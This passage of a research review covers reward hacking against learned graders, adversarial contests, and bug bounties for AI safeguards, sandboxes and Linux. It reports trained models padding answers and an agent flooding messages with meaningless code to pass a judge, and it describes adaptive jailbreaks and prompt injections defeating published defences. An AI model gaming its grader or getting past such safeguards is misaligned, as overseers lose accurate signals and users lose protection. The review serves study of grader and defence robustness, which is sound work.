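Developers can also replace the grader with a more accurate model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this helps. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), and a grader decided whether the answer met each criterion. If an answer met criteria worth 6 points out of 10, its reward was 0.6.

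The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

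| Grader used in training | Subject | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

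The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit and had GPT-5.4 sort them by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a grader might give full credit for advice to call an ambulance when the criterion also required advice not to drive. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a statement that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. A stronger model therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds, which limits its value as an independent check on a weaker one.

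Even a grader that applies its rubric correctly can reward bad answers. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

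The rubrics probably caused much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including things such as facts or disclaimers, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. A model could gain by adding more statements, whether or not they were true. Patching the grader would not help, just as a flawless Lean kernel can't fix a wrongly stated theorem. The rubrics would need penalties for false and irrelevant content.

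These results depend on the panel, which also consists of language models. Mahmoud and colleagues call it a stronger reference, not ground truth, and acknowledge that its members may share blind spots with the graders. The study also used only one training run per setting.

### A patch that held: the Gaia2 judge

Meta's researchers had more success with a grader that uses a language model for only part of the work. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. An ordinary program compares the agent's actions with a reference solution. It checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and the order and timing of the actions. A language model judges only free text, such as the wording of a message.

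When the researchers trained an agent against an early version of this grader, the agent learned to exploit the search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. It filled the message with increasingly complex code that answered nothing, which overwhelmed the grader and got a pass. The researchers then added a check on the message's style that was the same for every task. In later training runs, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

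The account is brief and gives no rates. The patch may have worked because the exploit looked nothing like an honest message, so a judge could reject it without knowing the right answer. A style check would be much less effective against a fluent, plausible message that names the wrong city.

Froger and colleagues also tested the grader on 450 runs that people had labelled. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were real successes. When a language model applied all the criteria by itself, agreement fell to 72%, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were successes. Replacing the model inside the combined grader with either of two others lowered agreement only to 96%, so dividing the work between program and model mattered far more than the choice of model. But the labelled runs came from agents attempting the benchmark in the ordinary way, so these figures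 don't show how well the grader would work against an agent trained to exploit it.

### Measuring the damage exactly

On most tasks that need a learned grader, nobody can calculate the right score. For *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate it. The model has to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, which gives 124,416 possible combinations. For each combination, the program can list the smallest sets of features that settle the decision.

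The exact score combines recall, the share of the deciding features that the explanation cites, with precision, the share of cited features that matter. Suppose three features settle the decision and the explanation cites those three plus five others. Recall is 3/3 = 1 and precision is 3/8 = 0.375, so the combined score, known as F1, is

2 × 1 × 0.375 / (1 + 0.375) ≈ 0.55.

A grader that measures only recall would give this padded explanation full marks.

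The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters against several flawed graders while the exact program scored every answer in the background. They also audited the graders by measuring how often each preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Grader used in training | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
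|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Language model finds the cited features, program scores them | 9% | 0.87 |
| Recall only | 13% | 0.69 |
| Exact program with 15% random errors per feature | 14% | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough | 21% | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 50% | 0.71 |

The audit of the language model used the policies from training, and the other percentages come from separate test cases, so small differences in that column mean little.

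Training against the grader that checked only whether the cited features were enough produced the clearest hacking. By the end of one run, that grader's average score was 0.94, while the true score had fallen to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three settled the decision. The medical rubrics had a similar flaw, since they rewarded inclusion and barely penalised excess. For the feature-citing task, the simple remedy is to include precision in the score, so that padding lowers it.

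The language model judge did no measurable harm, even though it began by scoring explanations too generously. But it only had to find which features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score. This was also only one run with one judge. The result supports using language models for narrow reading tasks inside a grader, but it provides little evidence about a judge that must decide whether medical advice is good.

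Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings. The grader that encouraged padding lowered the true score in all ten new runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. They could not explain the difference. In both sets of experiments, when graders made the same amount of error in ranking answers, those that were too generous did more damage than those that were too strict. They recommend auditing a grader before training and, if some error is unavoidable, preferring one that is too strict.

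### What public contests found

An audit covers only the wrong answers its designers thought of, but a public contest can bring in people who think of others. Researchers held such contests for image classifiers, which are also learned systems, well before language models became common judges.

Google Brain organised a competition between attacks and defences for image classifiers in 2017. Attacks were programs that slightly altered photographs to make classifiers mislabel them, and defences were classifiers meant to label the altered photographs correctly. The organisers ran 156 attacks against 107 defences on 5,000 secret images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winning defence scored 95.3% on average but only 11.8% against the attack it handled worst. The worst-case score is a better guide than the average for a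 checker that faces an optimizer, and the entry with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, came 24th.

The attackers in that contest did not know which classifiers they would face. In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini attacked the winning method with full knowledge of how it worked (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*). They used an existing technique to reduce its accuracy to 0%, with changes no larger than the smallest limit in the contest. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper from a later contest, reports that another 2017 defence, which randomly resized images, held up against attacks built for other classifiers but failed against attackers who knew about it.

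A 2018 contest at the NeurIPS conference measured how much an attacker had to alter an image before a classifier failed. It drew about 2,000 submissions. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning entry and reports that fooling it took changes 11.4% larger than fooling the runner-up. A score like this shows progress without implying that any entry is unbreakable.

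*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a permanent contest in which attackers would have the defences' full code. Classifiers would have to tell birds from bicycles in any image, but could decline to answer when unsure. The organisers would publish new attacks every week, and later defences would have to withstand all earlier attacks. The paper sets out the rules but reports no results from the contest.

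Research on language models largely returned to fixed tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give forbidden help. In a prompt injection, text that the model reads, such as an email, contains instructions that turn it against its user. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

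The researchers replaced the fixed attacks with adaptive ones, in which a program tries an attack and revises it based on the defended system's response. Success rates rose above 90% against most of the defences. One defence that had let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks let through 96% of the adaptive ones. Four of the 12 defences were detectors, which label text as safe or unsafe and so do much the same job as a learned grader. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Making the detectors stricter would have blocked more harmless text.

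The study also included a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges, even though they did not know which defences the organisers were using. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time. The search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find. The comparison does not show that a typical person is the better attacker, because hundreds of people had more chances than one search program.

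A regression suite of old exploits can catch a flaw that returns in a learned grader, but passing it is weak evidence that the grader will withstand new attacks, including those that a model in training may find.

### Who checks the judge?

If another language model decides whether an attack on a learned grader worked, an attacker may fool both models. Nasr and colleagues had a version of this problem when one of their attack programs learned to raise its score without exposing a real weakness in the defence. They checked all their reported attacks by hand, and in the public contest human judges settled appeals where the automatic evaluation had failed.

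A stronger model is not a reliable judge either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained models against language model judges and used a separate "gold" judge to measure the real quality of the answers. When the training judge was a reasoning model, the trained model's answers fooled the gold judge too, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. A third model added to check the gold judge could also be fooled.

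A human panel can end this regress when the grader's purpose is to reproduce human judgement, but people also disagree. The models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched medical and science experts about as well as experts match one another, so a human panel would not have given exact answers either. Brown and colleagues avoided most disagreement by choosing an easy question. An attack would count only if every human judge agreed that the picture showed a bird, or that it showed a bicycle, and the defender could appeal. Requiring unanimity on essays would exclude many real exploits. People are also slow, which is why Gray Swan's contest used AI judges first and kept people for reviews and appeals.

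Tasks with hidden exact answers don't need a referee's opinion. The organisers give the learned grader a problem and a proposed solution, but only an ordinary program has the answer key. If the grader passes a solution that fails the program's check, the attack has worked. These tasks are good for finding general weaknesses, such as a tendency to approve empty or confident-sounding answers. They cannot show whether the grader judges essays well, because essays have no answer key.

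Exact answers are less effective when used only occasionally to correct training. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced a flawed grader with an exact one. Using the exact grader on every tenth step was enough when the flaw would only have stalled progress. When the flaw would have caused a collapse, they needed it on every second step, and the model kept producing the text that triggered the flaw.

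Several judges voting together would be a cheap solution if their errors were independent. If each of nine judges is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

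where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges, a correlation of about 0.44 is enough to reduce the effective number to two. In the same study, cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Another method did better on most benchmarks, but nobody had tested either approach in training.

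Disagreement between judges is still useful for choosing which cases people should review. One study in the survey found that most of the answers judges disagreed on were wrong. But an exploit that fools every judge produces no disagreement, so people also need to review a random sample of the answers that all the judges accepted. If 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

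## Do bounties find flaws that other methods miss, and at what cost?

Bounties find serious flaws that a product's own staff have missed, often for less than the yearly cost of two extra employees. But the best studies cover browsers and websites, and their data predate AI agents that can find bugs by themselves. A maintainer can now pay for an AI search directly. In October 2026, OpenAI ran one on Linux and found 948 flaws at about $1,280 each in model fees. Almost nobody has tried both bounties and AI searches on the same target, and very little of the evidence concerns tools that check AI work.

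### Studies from before AI bug-finding

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties on two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 rewards for flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 rewards for flaws in Firefox. The rewarded flaws made up 28% of the vulnerabilities listed in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each company spent roughly $190,000 a year, which compared well with the cost of employing full-time security researchers.

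Google's browser bounty found more than twice as many flaws as Mozilla's for nearly the same money. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Google usually paid much less but offered far more for exceptional reports. The browsers differed in other ways too, so the payment scheme may not explain the gap. The typical recipient in both bounties earned only one reward, so a company that runs such a bounty gets a little work from many people, most of whom it would never have hired.

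Without outsiders' reports, Google's staff might still have found some of the same flaws soon afterwards. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring this in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a study of the same two browsers. They looked at how often different people independently reported the same flaw. If several people find a flaw, staff or criminals would probably have found it soon anyway. They also found significant differences between the types of flaw that outsiders reported, staff found and criminals exploited. Outsiders therefore added to the staff's work, although they did not always look for the same types of flaw as criminals.

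Costs also looked modest across a wider range of organisations. In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson (2020) analysed data from two platforms that host bounties and estimated that running a bounty programme for a year costs less, on average, than hiring two more software engineers. The comparison is useful for budgeting, but engineers would also repair flaws and do other work, while a bounty creates work for whoever reads the reports.

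A bounty's yield tends to fall over time. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne, a large bounty platform, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* Researchers became less likely to find another flaw in a product with each one they found, and rewards did not rise fast enough to compensate. If the chance of finding a flaw in a week falls from 50% to 10%, the reward has to grow fivefold to keep the expected pay the same. Researchers therefore had good reason to move to newly launched bounties, where easy flaws remained.

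Raising the pay may not help much. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne's data to estimate how the number of valid reports responds to the size of the rewards. They found a median elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, so doubling the pay would increase the number of valid reports by 7% to 15%. Bounties also received fewer valid reports as they aged, which is consistent with Maillart's account, but the launch of competing bounties had little effect, which is harder to reconcile with it. The estimate covers only the number of reports, and better pay could still attract reports of more serious flaws.

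These results come from people who searched mostly by hand, often for interest or reputation as well as money. A firm that runs AI agents for profit may respond much more strongly to pay. If a run costs $100 and has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the firm breaks even at a reward of $10,000, so it would do no runs for a $5,000 bounty but many for a $20,000 one. The firm can also keep running agents on an old product after people would have lost interest, though the agents too will run out of easy flaws.

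### Vercel's sandbox challenge

A bounty from the summer of 2026 shows how the work has changed. Vercel, a web hosting company, sells a sandbox where AI agents can run untrusted code. Each customer's code runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that should have no access to the real machine underneath or to other customers' data.

Vercel (2026) offered the public up to $1 million in total for breaking out of this sandbox between August 18 and September 1. Payments ranged from $1,000 for a low-severity flaw to $50,000 for one that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Vercel paid once for each root cause and required a live demonstration, so a finding based only on reading the code earned nothing.

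Yibelo's team at the security firm pwn.ai reported the one Critical finding in the final tally, according to *PwnEscape*. The team found the underlying flaw within three days. They showed on Vercel's live service that code in a sandbox could read the host machine's memory, and they took control of a host machine on their own computers.

The flaw was in Linux, not in Vercel's own software. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that almost every large cloud company relies on the same layer of Linux to keep customers apart. No entrant showed that they had read a customer's data. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) relays a report that Vercel paid $50,000 for the finding, the most it had offered for a single submission.

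Yibelo's team separately reported a way around the sandbox's network restrictions. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) described a network flaw that the startup AIR had found in the same product.

Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had an AI model without safeguards search the sandbox for flaws. The model mapped the system and wrote a program to test it with unusual inputs, but it did not escape. Yibelo's team also used a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but people with experience of attacking virtual machines chose where to look and checked the results. The bounty found something that one AI search had missed, but this isn't a fair test of the two methods, because the models were different and the team may have put in far more effort.

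Vercel had earlier run a bounty on its firewall, which is closer to a checker. In late 2025 attackers were exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, and the firewall had to tell malicious requests from harmless ones. Ubl's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* describes an offer of $50,000 for each new technique that got a malicious request through, in effect an exploit that caused a false accept.

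Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that 116 researchers found 20 distinct techniques for bypassing the company's firewall, and that Vercel paid out over $1 million. It shipped 20 updates to the firewall in 48 hours as the reports came in. The firewall was blocking as many as 2.3 million attempted attacks a day at the time, so Vercel was paying largely for speed. A benchmark's owner could rarely justify paying $50,000 for the discovery of a false accept, but an AI company about to start an expensive training run might.

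### What companies pay for a valid flaw

Public contests with large prizes also give some idea of what it costs to find flaws. At Pwn2Own, entrants attack current versions of commercial products using zero-days, flaws that the makers don't yet know about. securitypointbreak (2026) reports that the Berlin contest in May 2026 paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, compared with $1,078,750 for 29 the year before. Microsoft's Zero Day Quest, a contest for its cloud and AI products, drew more than 600 submissions in 2025, and the company paid over $1.6 million for them (Microsoft, 2025). OffSeq's *Microsoft Paid Out $2.3 Million at Zero Day Quest 2026 Hacking Contest* reports more than 80 high-impact flaws from the 2026 event, which had a prize pool of $5 million.

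Ordinary bounties can be much cheaper. The security company Sophos offers up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows protection software. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the company received seven valid reports in 2025 and paid $9,600 in total, with no reward above $2,000.

| Bounty or contest | Paid | Valid flaws | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, three years to about 2013 | $580,000 | 501 | $1,160 |
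| Firefox, three years to about 2013 | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |
| Sophos Windows software, 2025 | $9,600 | 7 | $1,370 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin, 2025 | $1,078,750 | 29 | $37,200 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin, 2026 | $1,298,250 | 47 | $27,600 |
| Zero Day Quest, 2026 | $2.3 million | Over 80 | Under $29,000 |
| Vercel firewall, 2025 | Over $1 million | 20 | About $50,000 |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 40, mostly because the organisers paid for different things. Pwn2Own pays for a working attack on a finished product, which may have to exploit several flaws in sequence, while the old Chrome bounty often paid for a single memory-handling error. The organisers also chose the amounts, so finding a flaw may have cost the winner much more or much less. None of the figures include the cost of the staff who wrote the rules, answered entrants and reproduced the attacks.

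Contest rules can also leave real flaws out of the count. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) records that one team could not get its exploit of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working in the time allowed. The attempt counted as a failure, whether or not the team had found a real flaw.

### Bounties run by AI companies

AI companies mostly use bounties to test their models' safeguards. OpenAI has a general safety bounty for cases where an agent causes harm, for instance after a prompt injection. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that OpenAI had rewarded six reports since July 2025 and that the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. The post suggests that the most likely reason for so few rewards is that the systems were already robust, but also that few people may know about the bounty or that OpenAI may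 interpret the rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI also asks that a reported problem occur in at least half of attempts. That would be a bad rule for a bounty on a grader, because a model in training can try an unreliable exploit thousands of times.

OpenAI has run separate bounties on biological risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. Entrants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer and finding. A later version, for GPT-5.5, offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to five questions.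 Secrecy makes sense when a successful entry might help someone build a weapon, but it lets OpenAI decide whether outsiders learn what the bounties found.

Anthropic has published more about its bounty on classifiers, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. Like the detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked, these classifiers resemble learned graders, so this is one of the few paid challenges directly relevant to checkers. Starting in August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

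Anthropic then rebuilt the classifiers to refuse less and opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. That comes to about $15 an hour, far less than a professional tester would charge, because most participants earned nothing. Later Anthropic bounties raised the top reward to $25,000 and then $35,000.

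Google's bounty for its AI products pays up to $20,000 and focuses on security flaws, such as an assistant leaking a user's private data. It excludes jailbreaks that only make a model produce forbidden text.

A bounty can also attract many entries but teach its organisers little. In 2022 OpenAI invited feedback on problems with ChatGPT, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 report from Rethink Priorities, cites a researcher who felt that none of the entries told OpenAI anything valuable and new, though they supplied more examples of known problems. The researcher blamed the contest's design and suggested that future entrants submit several examples of one specific problem. Entrants testing a grader would similarly submit several different wrong answers that pass because of the same flaw, which would also help the maintainers avoid fixing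 it too narrowly.

Rethink Priorities estimates that testing a new AI safety bounty would cost $50,000 to $500,000, plus one to six months of full-time work by project managers. Its preferred version, in which an independent organisation pays for demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, is at the top of that range. A bounty on a proof checker or a test suite could cost much less to judge, since a program can confirm most breaks, but someone would still have to write the terms and handle disputes.

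The report also gives a rule of thumb that ordinary bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. The contest in Nasr and colleagues' study came close, at just under $40 per participant. Vercel's firewall bounty paid out more than $8,600 per participant. Hard technical targets draw fewer people, so a bounty on a proof kernel is unlikely to attract participants in proportion to its budget.

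### Paying for an AI search directly

Instead of offering a bounty, an organisation can pay for computing time to search for flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system of AI agents that finds flaws in Linux, shows that they are real and writes repairs. In one run, the system validated 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The model fees came to $1.2 million.

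OpenAI had some agents look for suspicious code and others try to confirm the findings. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the agents identified 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated machines and built 1,169 working exploits. Merging exploits that relied on the same flaw left 948, at an average cost of $1,279 each, including the money spent on candidates that didn't lead to a working exploit.

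This is close to the average reward in the old Chrome bounty, unadjusted for inflation, and about one-seventeenth of the $21,337 base reward in Google's kernelCTF. The comparison with kernelCTF is somewhat inexact because that program also accepts flaws that are already public. Still, an attacker with access to a model like OpenAI's could find such flaws for far less than the bounty pays.

Several costs are missing from the $1,279:

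- **The model.** Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, notes that OpenAI used an unreleased model built for cybersecurity. The fees do not cover the research that produced it, and most maintainers could not have bought the same search.
- **The engineers.** Specialists designed the system of agents and the tests that confirmed each flaw. Another project would have to adapt these to its own software.
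- **Human review.** OpenAI's researchers check the results before sending them to Linux's maintainers. In a related project, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review findings before volunteers have to deal with them. If an engineer spent four hours on each flaw at $100 an hour, the cost per flaw would rise by $400, or nearly a third.
- **Repair.** Ten days after the run began, Linux had fixes for only 61 of the flaws.

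Cost figures for bounties omit many of the same expenses. Organisers also have to check and repair submissions and sometimes, like Google, read large numbers of worthless reports. A fair comparison would count staff time on both sides.

The average cost per flaw also depends heavily on how many flaws the target has. Linux is an enormous program changed by thousands of people, so a $1.2 million search can find hundreds of flaws. The same search of a small proof kernel with two remaining flaws would cost $600,000 per flaw even if it found both. A bounty on that kernel would cost little until somebody reported a valid flaw, because the searchers would bear the cost of failed searches. Direct search therefore looks better for large, untidy targets, such as a benchmark with a thousand separate test suites, while bounties look better for a small program that experts have already examined closely.

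Direct search is also getting cheaper quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a similar search with GPT-5.6 Sol and found 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. By October the average had fallen by more than half, even though Linux's developers had spent three months fixing flaws. Work by Maillart and colleagues suggests that the average should have risen as the easiest flaws ran out, so the stronger model evidently brought many more within reach. With any one model the returns should still diminish, so the average of $1,279 is a poor guide to what the 949th flaw would have cost.

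AI has made flaws easier to exploit as well as to find. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described a month after disclosing that limitation, did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years.

Some reported costs are far lower than OpenAI's but measure an easier task. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists results for 103 flaws that people had already discovered in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent solved flaws that had carried bounties worth $486,000 in total. Five of these had carried bounties of $55,000 each, and solving them cost between $1.87 and $17.99 per flaw. A maintainer could use such an agent to confirm incoming reports cheaply, but the figures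 don't show what it would cost to find new flaws.

### What nobody has measured

Few studies show what would have happened without the bounty. Researchers can count the reports that earned a reward, but they rarely know which of those flaws the maintainers would have found the next month, or which an AI search would have found for a few hundred dollars. Linux illustrates the difficulty. Google had been paying people to attack it through kernelCTF since 2023, and a single AI run still found 948 flaws, though some may have been in newer code. But Yibelo's team, using the same model as OpenAI's July search, found a critical flaw in Linux through Vercel's bounty a few weeks after that search. OpenAI was looking for a different kind of flaw, so this doesn't show that its system would have missed the one Yibelo's team found.

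Evidence on checkers is even thinner. The closest to a direct comparison is the study by Nasr and colleagues, in which human participants collectively outperformed an automated search. That result favours public contests for finding flaws in learned graders, at least compared with the search programs of 2025. For proof checkers and test suites, the better evidence is about direct search. Selsam's AI search of Lean's kernel led to six repairs, and the hacker-fixer loops hardened benchmark tasks for a few dollars per task. There are almost no comparable figures for paid public bounties on proof checkers or benchmark graders.

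Maintainers could collect them without much extra work. Before opening a bounty, they could run an AI search and keep a dated, private list of the flaws it found and what the search cost. They would repair anything urgent at once but leave the public test copy unchanged, so that entrants could still find the same flaws. When the bounty closed, they could compare their list with what the entrants found.

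Suppose the bounty cost $50,000, including staff time, and produced 20 valid flaws, 15 of which the AI search had already found. The bounty then cost $2,500 per valid flaw, but $10,000 for each of the five new ones. The maintainers might still think this worthwhile if the five included a way to prove False, and less so if all five were crashes.

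## How should rewards and entry rules be set?

A reward has to cover what hunters spend on searching, including the searches that fail. AI has made searching cheaper, so a bounty can attract hunters with smaller rewards. But with AI, writing a report also takes almost no effort, so entry rules now matter as much as the size of the reward. Rewards and entry rules are fairly easy to set when a program can confirm a false accept, but much harder when a person has to read every report, as the organisers of several large software bounties found in 2026.

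### The hunter's calculation

A hunter who cares only about money should search if

chance of success × prize > cost of the search.

If an AI search costs $300 in computing time and has a 1% chance of finding a valid flaw, the prize must exceed $30,000 for the search to be profitable on average. If a better model can do the same search for $30, a prize of just over $3,000 is enough.

Cheaper searches also attract more entrants. With a prize of $5,000, a search with a 1% chance of winning is worth $50 on average. If each search costs $300, nobody who does this calculation will enter. If it costs $30, a hunter gains an average of $20 per search and has good reason to run thousands.

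Those searches can produce a lot of wrong reports. A hunter with a doubtful finding has already spent the money for the search and only has to decide whether to send the report. If sending it takes a dollar's worth of time, a $5,000 prize justifies sending anything with a better than 1 in 5,000 chance of being valid. The programmer Bram Cohen points out in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that reports with a 1% chance used to be rare, because working out a possible attack by hand took far more effort than checking it.

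The break-even prize is too low for hunters who can afford only a few searches. Someone with $3,000 can pay for ten searches at $300 each and has a 90% chance of finding nothing. Competition raises the necessary prize further. If five teams run similar tools and the organisers pay only the first to report a flaw, each team's chance of getting paid falls to roughly a fifth, so the prize has to be about five times as large. These estimates assume that hunters respond to pay, but people searching by hand responded only weakly.

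### Does a bounty have to outbid misuse?

The usual advice is that a bounty must compete with what a flaw is worth to a criminal. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) notes that critical flaws can sell on grey markets for 10 to 100 times the official bounty. At the time, Apple paid at most $200,000, while the broker Zerodium reportedly offered $1.5 million for certain ways of breaking into an iPhone.

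This advice doesn't apply to a grader whose main attacker is a model in training, because training will reinforce an exploit no matter how much the developers pay people to report it. The bounty only has to cover the hunters' costs, and its upper limit is the expected damage from the flaw. If an unknown exploit has a 5% chance of ruining a $2 million training run, finding it beforehand is worth up to $100,000.

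A person who wants a theorem prize or a place on a leaderboard can compare the rewards on offer. In *blockchain theorem bounties*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Fomin (2024) presented an automatic market for proofs. Anyone could stake money on a theorem, and an Ethereum contract would pay whoever submitted a proof that the checker accepted. Kim Morrison asked for a bounty on False, to encourage people to attack the checker. Geoffrey Irving replied that every bounty was already a bounty on False, because anyone who proved False could claim them all. An earlier proof market, proofmarket.org, closed because of consistency bugs in its verifier, according to *Mathematics as a service* (amacfie, 2020).

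Some checkers control far more money. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes flaws in six programs that check cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. An attacker could use these flaws to "prove" false statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. OtterSec warns that on a blockchain, such a flaw could let attackers collect $1 million they aren't owed.

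Organisers can make misuse less valuable instead of raising the bounty. One participant in Fomin's discussion estimated that funding the cash prizes Paul Erdős offered for solving mathematical problems would take $33,817. If one checker controlled all that money and paid immediately, a dishonest person with a proof of False would ignore a $5,000 bounty and claim the prizes. Bolton Bailey suggested holding every payment for about a week and giving a trusted group control of the money if anyone discovered a proof of False in that time. The prizes would then be worth more than the bounty only if the dishonest person had a better than 15% chance of escaping notice.

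### Hydra: paying when independent programs disagree

Breidenbach and colleagues designed a scheme, Hydra, in which a small bounty can protect a large sum. They built it for Ethereum contracts, which hold money that a bug may release to a thief. Several programmers write the same contract independently, preferably in different languages. Each version is called a head, and they work together as follows:

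1. Every head receives each user's request.
2. If all the heads give the same answer, the contract acts on it.
3. If any of them differ, at least one has a bug. The contract cancels the request, pays a bounty to the user who sent it, and stops.
4. A backup procedure returns the remaining money to its owners.

A bug in one head is enough to earn the bounty, but a thief needs an attack that makes every head give the same wrong answer. The exploit gap measures how much harder that is:

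gap = chance that an attack fools at least one head ÷ chance that it fools them all in the same way.

If three heads each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1³ = 0.1%. The gap is the ratio of the two, 271. Real programs are less independent because programmers tend to make similar mistakes. In an older NASA experiment, a majority vote among three programs made some kinds of failure only about five times rarer. Breidenbach and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that requiring all three to agree gave a gap of at least 75, and 4,400 on average.

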